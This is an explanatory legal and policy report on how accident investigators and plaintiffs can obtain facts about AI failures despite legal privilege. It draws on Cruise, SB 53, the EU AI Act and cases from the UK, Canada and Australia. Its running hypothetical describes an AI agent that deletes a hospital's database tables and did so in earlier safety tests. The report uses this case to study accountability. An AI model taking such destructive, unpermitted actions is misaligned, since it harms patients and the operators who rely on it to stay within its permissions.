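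The NTSB could investigate a robotaxi crash, a collision involving a ship steered by AI, or a train accident that followed a mistake by an AI dispatcher. Its statute also lets it investigate other transport accidents that are catastrophic or involve recurring problems. It has no general power over AI, so it could not investigate an attack on a software platform or an AI agent's deletion of a hospital database. If the same agent had caused a crash by sending an ambulance the wrong way down a highway, the NTSB could examine the same software and perhaps the same fault. Proposals for a similar body for AI accidents are meant to fill this gap.

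### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise employees met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said they had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not told it about the dragging. Cruise said it had played the full video. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the cars' safety.

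Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers found that Cruise tried to play the full video in its meetings with officials, but that a poor internet connection probably prevented some of them from seeing it properly. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it aloud because they wanted the video to show it. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meeting with the department.

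Cruise also left the dragging out of crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that regulates car safety. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. It also paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

None of this depended on privilege. The dragging was a fact, recorded on video and in the car's data, and Cruise would have had no good ground for withholding it. Officials ran into trouble because they relied on the company's account before they had the records. California's Office of Emergency Services would similarly rely on a few sentences under SB 53. A filing that described the hospital deletion but omitted the earlier safety tests could mislead the state in the same way, and the state might have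 no video to check it against.

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a General Motors subsidiary. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business a year later. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. The office therefore could not put the same pressure on an AI developer.

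That pressure may also explain why Cruise published so much. Its lawyers' report came with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact and therefore tried to pull over. Cruise could have tried to withhold this analysis, the equivalent of record D, as privileged, but it needed officials to trust it again. A company that needs no permit has less reason to disclose such an analysis.

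### What employees may tell officials

An employee might tell a regulator what the company has left out. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It prohibits a frontier developer from using a contract or policy to stop them from disclosing serious risks, and from punishing them if they do. They may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

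California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also protects other employees, but only if they reasonably believe that what they report breaks the law. LawAI points out that neither law covers contractors, who often do red teaming and other safety tests. LawAI also criticizes the catastrophic-risk threshold, because a danger of 49 deaths would fall below it. California's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, though an employee can also sue for damages. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but LawAI describes New York's existing protections as broader than California's in some respects.

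Deleting one hospital's schedule would rarely qualify as a catastrophic risk. A tester would therefore be better protected if she reported that her company had broken the law, for example by failing to report a critical safety incident.

She can tell the attorney general that the agent deleted tables in 4 of 50 tests, because she saw it happen. Handing over record E is riskier, because the general whistleblower law does not protect her from her employer if she breaches lawyer-client privilege (section 1102.5(g), on FindLaw). SB 53's section for covered employees contains no such exception. A covered employee could therefore argue that lawmakers meant to protect her even when the proof of a catastrophic danger is in a lawyer's memo. The company would reply that lawmakers would not have changed such an important rule without saying so. The wording supports the employee's argument, but the argument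 is untested, and she would risk her job by relying on it.

A company keeps its privilege over a memo that an employee gives to the state without permission, even if the law protects her from dismissal. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the power to waive a company's attorney-client privilege belongs to its management, normally acting through its officers and directors. The employee therefore cannot waive the privilege on the company's behalf, and the company can demand the memo back and try to stop the state from using it. Government lawyers who read such a document risk being removed from the case, so agencies often have separate staff check for privileged material first.

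The company might also try to make employees' warnings privileged. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings, and a company could have its general counsel run it. Under *Upjohn*, a message sent to counsel so that the company could get legal advice might be privileged, though the channel's main purpose is arguably to comply with the act. Even if the message is privileged, the tester could still give the attorney general the same facts. She could also say that a spreadsheet of the 50 tests exists and where the safety team keeps it. The state could then subpoena the spreadsheet by name, and the company would have to hand it over or defend its claim of privilege.

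## Do the EU, the UK, Canada and Australia answer differently?

A US regulator investigating the hospital deletion can demand the run log, but it usually has to accept a valid claim of privilege over counsel's memo. If the company had sold the same agent to hospitals in Rotterdam, London, Toronto and Sydney, the authorities there would apply different rules. All these rules protect confidential legal advice to some extent. They differ most over in-house lawyers and reports that serve more than one purpose.

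### In-house lawyers in the EU

In February 2003, European Commission officials searched the premises of Akzo Nobel Chemicals and its subsidiary Akcros near Manchester for evidence of anti-competitive practices. They copied two emails between Akcros's general manager and a lawyer in Akzo's legal department. The lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar, and his contract required Akzo to respect his professional independence. The companies claimed the emails were privileged.

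The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the claim in *Akzo v. European Commission* (2010). It applied two conditions from a 1982 ruling, *AM & S*. The communication must be connected with the client's rights of defence, and the lawyer must be independent, meaning that the client does not employ him. The Court reasoned that an employee depends financially on his employer and cannot ignore its commercial strategy, whatever the terms of his contract. Mr S. also coordinated Akzo's compliance with competition law, which tied him more closely to the business.

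The companies answered that Mr S. had the same professional duties as any other Dutch lawyer, and that businesses need confidential in-house advice to follow complicated rules. The second argument resembles the reasoning in *Upjohn*, where a general counsel had helped run the inquiry. The Court instead looked at national laws and found no clear trend among the 27 member states toward protecting in-house lawyers. The Court's argument from economic dependence is not very strong, since an outside firm may also find it hard to stand up to a client that provides most of its income.

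Under these rules, the Commission could read the messages from the AI company's general counsel to the engineers and her January request for safety tests. It could also read record E, the memo to the directors, if she wrote it herself. A memo from an outside lawyer would be safer, but *AM & S* also required the lawyer to be entitled to practise in a member state, so a memo from a New York firm might not qualify. A company that expects a Commission inquiry therefore has good reason to put a European law firm in charge from the first day.

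In *Akzo* in 2007, the EU's lower court accepted that a company's preparatory papers could be privileged even if no lawyer wrote them, but only if the company had drawn them up exclusively to seek advice from an outside lawyer. That is stricter than any of the US tests for a document with two purposes.

*Akzo* covers only the Commission's competition inquiries. The Court accepted that national authorities might follow different rules, so a Dutch authority might have had to leave Mr S.'s emails alone. National law can also protect companies less than they expect. In 2017, prosecutors in Munich searched the offices of Jones Day, the US law firm that Volkswagen had hired to investigate its cheating on emissions tests. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed them to use the material they had seized.

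### Incident reports under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has rules on keeping logs and two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones.

As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

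- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is much lower than California's or New York's. One patient who became seriously ill because she missed an operation would meet it, and nobody would have to show that the agent had escaped control.

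| | Article 73 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The provider of a high-risk system | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
| Who receives the report | A national authority | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for most other incidents | "Without undue delay" |
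| Position in December 2026 | Probably no practical effect yet | In force since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |

The start date of Article 73 is open to argument. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave it as August 2026. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it arguably already applies, but it has little practical effect until the rules in Chapter III that decide which systems are high-risk apply too.

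Once Article 73 takes effect, the provider must report the incident, investigate it promptly, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The duty to investigate would make it harder to claim that a company commissioned a report like record D only because it expected lawsuits.

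Article 55 requires the provider to document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. A voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days and calls for a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. This is far more than California's "short and plain statement" and overlaps with much of record D.

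The hospital deletion might still go unreported. The agent may not count as high-risk, and if the company built it on another firm's model, only that firm would have duties under Article 55.

### What European authorities can demand

The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its documentation and any further information needed to check compliance, and it can also test the model. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. National authorities can demand the documentation and test data for high-risk systems and, on stricter conditions, the source code.

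The AI Act does not expressly protect communications with lawyers. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but this limits what they may do with a document once they have it. If the Commission asks for a lawyer's memo, general EU law determines whether the company can refuse. The EU courts would probably start from *AM & S* and *Akzo*, though both were competition cases and no court seems to have applied them to an AI inquiry. If a national authority asks, national law applies, so the Commission could be entitled to inspect a memo that the company could withhold from a Dutch authority.

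### Two kinds of privilege in English law

The law of England and Wales recognizes two kinds of privilege. Legal advice privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, including an in-house lawyer, made to give or get legal advice. Litigation privilege also protects communications with outsiders, such as a forensic consultant, but only if the dominant purpose of the communication is a lawsuit or prosecution that someone already has good reason to expect.

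In England, legal advice privilege does not extend to outsiders, so English law has no real equivalent of the Kovel doctrine, and record D depends on litigation privilege. Litigation privilege is harder to establish than US work product protection but harder to overcome. An English patient could not get the factual parts of the report by showing she needed them.

The leading case on internal investigations began in December 2010, when a whistleblower's email alleged corruption at a Kazakh subsidiary of the mining company ENRC. The company's lawyers made notes of about 184 interviews, and forensic accountants reviewed its books. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, asked the courts to declare that the resulting records were not privileged, and the trial judge largely agreed.

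*SFO v. ENRC* (Leveson, Vos and McCombe, 2018) reversed that ruling on appeal. The trial judge had thought ENRC could not reasonably expect a prosecution until it knew more about what it had done. The appeal judges disagreed, because a large company often has to investigate before it can tell whether an accusation is true. ENRC's head of compliance had predicted a dawn raid by the SFO "before summer's over", and its lawyers had warned of criminal proceedings. The decision is more generous to companies than the *Rutter's* ruling in Pennsylvania, where a company that only suspected a breach could not yet expect a lawsuit. The appeal judges also held that privilege covers work done to avoid or settle a case as well as work done to fight one.

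The SFO argued that ENRC had mainly wanted to establish the facts and improve its compliance. The Court of Appeal answered that criminal law gives compliance rules their force, so investigating the allegations was part of preparing a defence. It added that companies might not investigate at all if they had to reveal what they found. Like the US Supreme Court in *Upjohn*, it offered no evidence for this prediction.

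The judges had to distinguish an older case, *Waugh v. British Railways Board*, which is closer to the hospital deletion. After a fatal railway accident, the board's officers wrote a report both to improve safety and to deal with litigation, and the two purposes were equally important. The board wrote such reports after every accident, whether or not it expected a lawsuit. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the report was not privileged because litigation was not its dominant purpose.

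In another case, insurers investigated a fire because they suspected the policyholder had started it. Their reports were privileged, since the insurers wanted to know the cause only to decide whether to fight the claim. An AI company that has to repair its agent is more like the railway board, because it also needs to know the cause to make the repair.

English legal advice privilege also covers fewer interviews. Under the 2003 ruling in *Three Rivers (No 5)*, it protects what an employee tells the company's lawyers only if the company has given that employee the task of seeking and receiving legal advice. Most of the questionnaires in *Upjohn* would have failed this test. If the AI company's lawyers interviewed the engineer who changed the permissions, their notes would probably be protected only if litigation privilege applied. Leveson and his Court of Appeal colleagues saw much force in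 the criticism that this rule puts large companies at a disadvantage, but only the UK Supreme Court can change it.

Picken, a High Court judge, has since limited its effect. Cleary Gottlieb's *Charting New Waters* (2026) explains that legal advice privilege can now cover documents that members of a company's "client group" write or send to one another, if the dominant purpose is legal advice. That would help directors who discuss record E among themselves, but not the engineer, who is unlikely to belong to the client group.

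### British regulators and the Sports Direct case

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, demanded documents from the retailer Sports Direct while investigating the audit of the company. A High Court judge ordered Sports Direct to hand over privileged emails. He reasoned that giving them to a regulator for a confidential investigation of someone else would not infringe the privilege, or would infringe it only technically.

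In February 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected that argument, which would have been very useful to an accident investigator with no interest in suing the company. Legal Futures' *No special rules allowing regulators to override LPP* reports that Lady Justice Rose found no principle under which disclosure to a regulator sometimes leaves privilege intact. The regulations that gave the FRC its powers also clearly exempted privileged documents. A British investigator who wants privileged records would therefore need a statute that overrides privilege.

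The FRC did win on attachments. The FRC's *The Financial Reporting Council v Sports Direct International plc* (2020) explains that attaching a document to a privileged email does not automatically make the document privileged, and that the company has to hand over any attachments that are not privileged. An English regulator could therefore get a copy of the hospital agent's run log even if the engineers had attached it to a request for legal advice.

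### Confidential papers in public AI tools

In November 2025, the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals in the UK, considered two cases in which legal advisers had cited nonexistent rulings. One adviser also admitted pasting official decision letters into ChatGPT to summarize them for clients. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the tribunal warned that putting confidential documents into an "open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them in the public domain and waives privilege. It said that "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot do not carry these risks.

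Osborne Clarke's *Dispute resolution* describes this as the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on AI tools and legal privilege. The comment carries limited weight, because the cases were about false citations and a tribunal's remarks do not bind the High Court. The reasoning is also shaky, because ChatGPT is not open-source software and a private conversation with it does not appear on the public internet. The provider's terms matter more, as in the debate over *Heppner*.

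The Chancellor of the High Court, a senior judge, was more cautious in an April 2026 speech, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). The Chancellor accepted that there may be more to say about what happens to information in public tools, but warned that nobody can assume it stays confidential. The Chancellor also noted that in 2013 the Supreme Court refused to extend legal advice privilege to tax advice from accountants. Anyone claiming the privilege for a chatbot's advice would have to overcome that decision. But the Chancellor found it hard to see how a lawyer's use of a secure AI system could affect a client's privilege.

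An English court would therefore probably not find that the AI company waived privilege if its general counsel asked a secure system to summarize record D. If an engineer pasted the report into a free chatbot, however, the patient would cite the tribunal's decision to argue that privilege was lost.

### The LifeLabs breach in Canada

Canadian courts also use a dominant purpose test for litigation privilege, and they strongly protect legal advice. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Canada held that Alberta's privacy commissioner could not make a university hand over documents protected by solicitor-client privilege, Canada's term for legal advice privilege. The commissioner's statute allowed her to demand records despite "any privilege of the law of evidence", but the Court did not consider those words clear enough to override the privilege.

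In a later case, information reached the public another way. In 2019, hackers stole the data of millions of Canadians from LifeLabs, a medical testing company. The privacy commissioners of Ontario and British Columbia jointly investigated and finished their report in June 2020. LifeLabs tried to stop them from publishing parts of it, claiming privilege over material that included a report by the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, messages between its negotiators and the hackers, and an analysis of whose data the hackers had taken.

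The Ontario Divisional Court ruled against LifeLabs in April 2024, holding that facts do not become privileged just because a company puts them in a privileged document. Ontario's health privacy law required LifeLabs to investigate the breach, contain it and answer the commissioner's questions, and the company could not avoid those duties by having its lawyers collect the answers. The court also agreed with the commissioners that LifeLabs had not produced enough evidence to support its privilege claims.

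*Upjohn* makes the same distinction between facts and communications, but it leaves an American agency to find the facts by questioning witnesses. In *LifeLabs*, the commissioners already had the facts and could publish them. The ruling did not give them a general power to publish lawyers' advice, and it would help them less if a company had refused to supply anything.

Some records of an investigation can be privileged even if the law required the investigation. When a worker died at an oil sands site in 2014, the energy company Suncor investigated, as Alberta's workplace safety law required, and claimed privilege over the results. Alberta's Court of Appeal accepted in 2017 that some of the records might qualify, since a company can face a statutory inquiry and a likely prosecution at the same time. But Suncor could not treat everything its investigators had gathered as privileged, and had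 to justify its claims based on the purpose of particular documents. This approach is sensible for AI accidents, because an inquiry into one may produce both engineers' measurements and lawyers' notes.

### The Optus report in Australia

In September 2022, hackers took personal data belonging to nearly 10 million current and former customers of Optus, an Australian telecommunications company. Optus announced in early October that the consulting firm Deloitte would review the attack and the company's security. Optus's chief executive said publicly that the review would help the company understand the attack and prevent another. Later that month, an outside law firm formally hired Deloitte.

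Customers who were suing Optus asked for the report. Optus's general counsel testified that he had wanted it for legal advice and for the litigation he expected. Justice Beach of the Federal Court accepted that this was one purpose, but found that Optus had also wanted to learn the root cause for its own management and to review how it handled cyber risk. He was not satisfied that the legal purpose was dominant, and the Full Federal Court upheld his decision in May 2024.

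The courts gave more weight to what the chief executive and the board had said when they chose Deloitte than to what the general counsel later said about his own aims. Optus then hired Deloitte through lawyers, but that did not change why it had wanted the review. *Capital One* depended on similar evidence, but the Australian test is easier to apply because the judge only had to decide which purpose was dominant, not what Optus would have commissioned if litigation had been unlikely.

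An Australian regulator, like the customers, has no automatic right to see privileged documents. In 2002 the country's highest court held that the competition regulator's power to demand documents did not override privilege, because the statute did not clearly exclude it.

### The forensic report outside the US (record D)

In an American court, it helps the company that the outside law firm hired and paid the consultant. Elsewhere that matters less than the reason the company wanted the report:

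| Who asks for it | What the company would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | If the Court's competition rules apply, that the consultant wrote it exclusively so that an independent European lawyer could advise on the company's defence | The Commission gets the report |
| An English regulator | That litigation was the dominant purpose | The regulator gets it if the company relied on it to fix the agent; otherwise the company can probably withhold it |
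| Ontario's privacy commissioner | The same, and this would protect the report but not the facts in it | The commissioner can probably publish the facts she obtains |
| An Australian regulator | That legal advice or litigation was the dominant purpose | Much the same as in England, with close attention to what executives said at the time |

If record D replaced the engineers' own review, the company needed it for repairs at least as much as for lawsuits. Its privilege claim should then fail in England under *Waugh* and in Australia under *Optus*, but an American court that asks only whether litigation was a real reason for the report might still protect the record. If the engineers had investigated separately, the company would have a good claim in England and Australia. Its claim before the Commission would still be weak if record D recommended changes to the agent, because the consultant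 would then have written it partly for the engineers.

The Commission could therefore get the most documents, including in-house counsel's messages about the report. But its powers under the AI Act mainly concern general-purpose models, and a supplier that built its agent on another firm's model might be outside them. In that case, a national authority would take over and apply its own country's privilege rules.

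Ontario probably offers the most to an accident investigator in the hospital deletion case. Its health privacy law covers lost patient records as well as stolen ones, so the commissioner could investigate, require answers and warn other hospitals about what went wrong, even if record D stayed private. She would not have these powers over an AI accident that involved no personal information, such as a robot injuring a warehouse worker.

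She might also have to wait. LifeLabs challenged the commissioners' findings in court and then tried to appeal, and the public did not see the report until November 2024, more than four years after the commissioners finished it.

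## Which rules would give investigators the facts without ending legal confidentiality?

Ontario's privacy commissioner could establish what happened at LifeLabs without reading any lawyer's advice, because a statute required the company to answer her questions. Most AI accidents fall under no such statute. Reformers have suggested several ways to get the facts to investigators. These proposals would mainly affect the logs, tests and forensic report, and all of them would keep record E, counsel's memo to the directors, confidential.

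### The case for leaving the law alone

Candid legal advice can prevent accidents. A general counsel who hears in January that the agent deleted tables in 4 of 50 tests can tell the company to delay the launch. If the engineers thought a jury might read that conversation, they might not have it. Advice that prevents an accident also prevents the lawsuit, so its benefits are much harder to see than the documents companies withhold.

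Courts already reject many weak privilege claims. Capital One and Clark Hill had to hand over their breach reports, and OpenAI had to produce its spreadsheet of test prompts. Lawyers also know the existing rules. The Sedona Conference, a US legal research institute that wants reform, concedes in its *Commentary on Application of Attorney-Client Privilege and Work-Product Protection* (2020) that current law is fairly predictable and that courts would have no precedents for applying a replacement.

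But a court can reject a weak claim only if someone challenges it, and an accident investigator may have no lawsuit in which to do so. Successful challenges can also discourage written reports, and some breach lawyers told researchers that they had fewer reports written after *Capital One*. Schwarcz and colleagues think these lawyers overestimate the risk of disclosure, because few cyber incidents lead to lawsuits and few of those lawsuits reach discovery. If that is right, better-informed clients could solve part of the problem without a new law.

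### A privilege for safety findings

The Sedona Conference proposed a new privilege for material a company prepares in anticipation of a cybersecurity threat or in response to one, whether or not a lawyer is involved. It would cover only people's opinions, assessments and theories. It would not cover computer-generated logs or automated scans, because they record no human judgment that disclosure might discourage. An opponent could overcome the privilege by showing substantial need. An AI version would protect an engineer's theory that a vague request caused the deletion, but not the run log.

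This would give companies less reason to put lawyers in charge of technical work. Engineers could write an account of what they thought had gone wrong without first asking the general counsel to commission it.

Troutman Pepper's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info* (2019) objected that a new privilege could create more confusion than it removed, because judges would have to decide how immediate a threat must be and what counts as a non-lawyer's "mental impressions", while companies would still claim the old protections. The law firm also asked why cybersecurity should get special treatment when every company faces uncertainty about privilege.

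The Sedona Conference replied that it had borrowed its wording from existing rules, and that a clear route to protection might reduce disputes overall. It justified special treatment partly by citing the threat from criminals and foreign states, and argued that current law is unfair to the victims of attacks. That reasoning doesn't apply well to the hospital deletion, where nobody attacked the company and its own product caused the damage.

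Legislators would probably have to create a privilege for organizations that examine their own failings. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to protect professors' confidential reviews of their colleagues, and doubted that disclosure would make reviewers much less candid. Several lower courts have since relied on that decision to reject a general privilege for self-examination.

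Schwarcz and colleagues propose a narrower but stronger privilege. It would begin with the incident, so it would not cover record C, the safety tests before launch. It would cover record D, the forensic report, and the engineers' discussions of the failure. The company could share this material with regulators, insurers and business partners without waiving the privilege, so it could send record D to the 200 other hospitals that use the agent.

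They also suggest extending Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which stops plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove earlier fault. A wider rule could cover more of a company's response to an incident, though it might not cover a recommendation the company ignored.

This could hide the kind of report that Capital One's customers won access to. Schwarcz and colleagues accept that confidentiality alone could weaken accountability, so they would combine it with new duties to report incidents and preserve evidence.

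### Twenty years of the Patient Safety Act

American hospitals already have a privilege of this kind. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can analyze a medical error and send the analysis to a "patient safety organization", which is listed by the federal health department and looks for ways to prevent similar errors. The analysis is then privileged in federal and state lawsuits, even if no lawyer was involved. The privilege does not cover patients' medical records or information that exists separately from this reporting system.

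*What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* (Milch, 2021) proposed copying the act for data breaches. A company would get the privilege only if it promptly shared its findings with an approved organization, and the underlying logs would remain open to discovery. Milch, a former general counsel of Verizon, thought the privilege should depend on sharing because protecting companies that chose to share had achieved little. A 2015 law let companies send certain threat information to the government without waiving privilege, but two years into the program, only nine non-federal organizations were sharing information through its automated network.

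A Kentucky case shows how far the act's protection extends. In May 2022 a patient named Marietta Jones fell on her way to the bathroom at a Baptist Health hospital and broke her hip. Because of her illness, she did not remember the fall, and the trial court found nothing in her medical record about how it happened. The hospital withheld an 8-page incident report, written the day she fell, and a 40-page root cause analysis.

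Bisig (2025), writing for the Kentucky Supreme Court in *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen*, held that Jones, the patient, could have the incident report because state regulations required hospitals to track incidents. The hospital could withhold the entire analysis, including its facts. The trial judge had ordered the hospital to release those facts, but Bisig found nothing in the act that let a patient obtain them by showing need. Jones could still question witnesses and ask for other documents. She was still worse off than under work product protection, which would have given a patient with no memory of the accident a good argument for getting at least the factual passages.

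The act can also protect documents that serve several purposes. Tara Loux, a doctor dismissed by the Florida hospital group BayCare after surgical errors, wanted its files on other doctors who had made mistakes and kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered BayCare to produce them because it also used them for internal reviews. In *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc.* (Brasher, 2024), the Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling because the act does not require documents to have a "sole purpose". BayCare had kept separate records for its reports to the state. The trial judge then reconsidered and held that the files were privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024).

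Other courts have read the act more narrowly. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that it did not cover incident reports that patients had a right to see under the state constitution. MedCity News reported that a Pennsylvania appeals court refused to protect one hospital's event report and root cause analysis. New York's first appellate decision on the privilege also ordered disclosure, according to Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division's First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026). After two decades, a hospital still cannot be sure that its analysis will stay confidential. This supports Troutman Pepper's warning about new privileges.

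The act might already prevent the patient in the running example from getting her hospital's analysis of the deletion, if the hospital did that analysis for a patient safety organization. The AI company could not protect record D in the same way because it is not a healthcare provider. She might therefore find it easier to get the company's account of what went wrong than the hospital's.

### Confidential reports from pilots

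On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines.

NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it accounts of mistakes and hazards, and NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The rules of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, prevent it from using the reports to punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the Federal Aviation Administration learns of it some other way.

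An AI version of this scheme could help before an accident. A tester who saw the agent delete tables in 4 of 50 tests could report it, and other developers using the same model could then check their own products. But the existing scheme's ban on using reports for punishment does not cover accidents or crimes, so a similar scheme for AI would not have protected someone who reported the hospital deletion itself.

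Protection from a regulator is not privilege against injured passengers either. Federal judges have disagreed about whether privilege covers reports made under the separate programs that airlines run. One in Florida protected pilots' reports after an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, while one in Kentucky refused to protect such reports after a Comair crash at Lexington in 2006.

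Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but perhaps only one company sells a scheduling agent to hospitals. NASA's method would work best for faults in a model that many companies use.

### A fixed set of technical records

Record D matters less if the patient can get the evidence the consultant used. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that a serious breach could trigger compulsory evidence collection, separate from the company's own investigation. A private firm or the technology provider would copy server logs, files and disk images, and plaintiffs would receive them in discovery. For the hospital deletion, a useful set might look like this:

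| Record the company must keep | What it could answer without record D |
|---|---|
| The run log, with the full text given to the model | What someone asked the agent to do, and which command deleted the tables |
| The history of the agent's permissions | Who let it delete tables, and whether anyone reviewed the change |
| A working copy of the model version and its settings | How often the failure happens when someone repeats the task |
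| Results of safety tests before launch | Whether the company had any warning |

A legal duty to keep a record, like the duty to keep logs under the EU's AI Act, would avoid most arguments about why the company made the record. In the Kentucky case, the privilege had no exception for need, but it still did not cover the compulsory incident report.

Good records can also help a company keep its analysis confidential. The Sedona Conference points out that the customers suing Experian could not get its forensic report because they could obtain the server images it was based on and have their own expert examine them.

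Without such a duty, the evidence may not exist. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a Canadian case about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that immigration officers used to process visa applications. Applicants suspected that the way it displayed their information had influenced the officers, but the government deleted the spreadsheets every day. The judge said this might not be best practice but ordered no change. In an American case about tenant-screening software, the supplier had recorded race only for applicants whom it matched with a criminal record, so nobody could compare the software's effects by race across all applicants, and no court order could have produced the missing data.

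One objection is that keeping more records threatens privacy, since a large store of logs like record A would attract hackers. The law could reduce this risk by requiring companies to keep logs briefly, and for longer only after a serious incident. That works for a deleted database, which someone will notice at once, but less well for an agent that ranks emergency patients slightly wrongly for months.

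Raw records are also little use to someone who cannot interpret them. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest requiring software that turns the evidence into a standard report, and one forensic firm showed them a tool that did this for hacked email accounts. A similar tool could identify the command that deleted the tables, but it could not show why an engineer had thought the agent needed permission to delete them.

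### A court test for access

Cen and colleagues studied lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and found that challengers often need evidence to justify their request for access, but that evidence is inside the system. The researchers call this the "privatization of proof".

They found 24 criminal cases in which the two sides fought over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. Some judges thought that published descriptions and validation studies gave defendants enough information. A New Jersey court disagreed in 2021, noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies. An audit of a similar program's code had also revealed an undocumented step that discarded some DNA data and could overstate the likelihood of guilt.

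Companies in these cases mostly objected that producing the evidence would reveal trade secrets, invade other people's privacy, or cost too much. These objections may block more AI evidence than legal privilege does, since they can apply to the model and its data, which privilege rarely covers. The TrueAllele figures cannot prove this, because they come from criminal cases about a single product.

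Privilege became an issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates. Workday withheld bias audits that its in-house lawyers had directed. It argued that even the underlying data was work product because the lawyers had chosen which fields to include. It also said it no longer had the dataset. The judge asked for further arguments instead of ruling.

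The researchers propose a three-part test for such disputes:

1. **Compare what each side has.** The judge looks at access to the model, data, documents, logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. The request fails if the person making it can already prove her claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.
2. **Compare benefit with risk.** The judge works out the least access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim and uses it as a baseline. The request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as the baseline's.
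3. **Consider substitutes.** The company may offer another kind of access if it would do the same job and would not lower the ratio. It could even choose to let the jury assume that the missing evidence was unfavorable.

Benefit here means what it would cost the requester to recreate the access for herself. Risk means what the company might lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The second step is therefore:

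benefit of request ÷ risk of request ≥ benefit of baseline ÷ risk of baseline

Suppose the baseline is a chance to run the failed agent on a copy of the database. It would cost the patient $400,000 to recreate this test, and the company's expected loss from allowing it is $100,000, so the baseline ratio is 4. If she asks for the permission history and early test results, worth $300,000 to her with an expected loss to the company of $50,000, the ratio is 6 and her request passes because it exceeds the baseline. If she asks for the model's weights, worth $20 million to her with an expected loss of $10 million, the ratio is 2 and her request fails.

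Judges would struggle to find real figures like these, and the side with more money could hire more experts to argue about them. The measure of benefit is also odd, because a huge dataset may be very expensive to recreate yet prove almost nothing. Cen and colleagues reply that the first step screens out irrelevant requests and that judges already weigh similar factors. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a judge weighed seven such factors to decide whether a bank had to restore old emails from backup tapes, and had the bank test a sample first. The new test would probably work better as a checklist than as a calculation.

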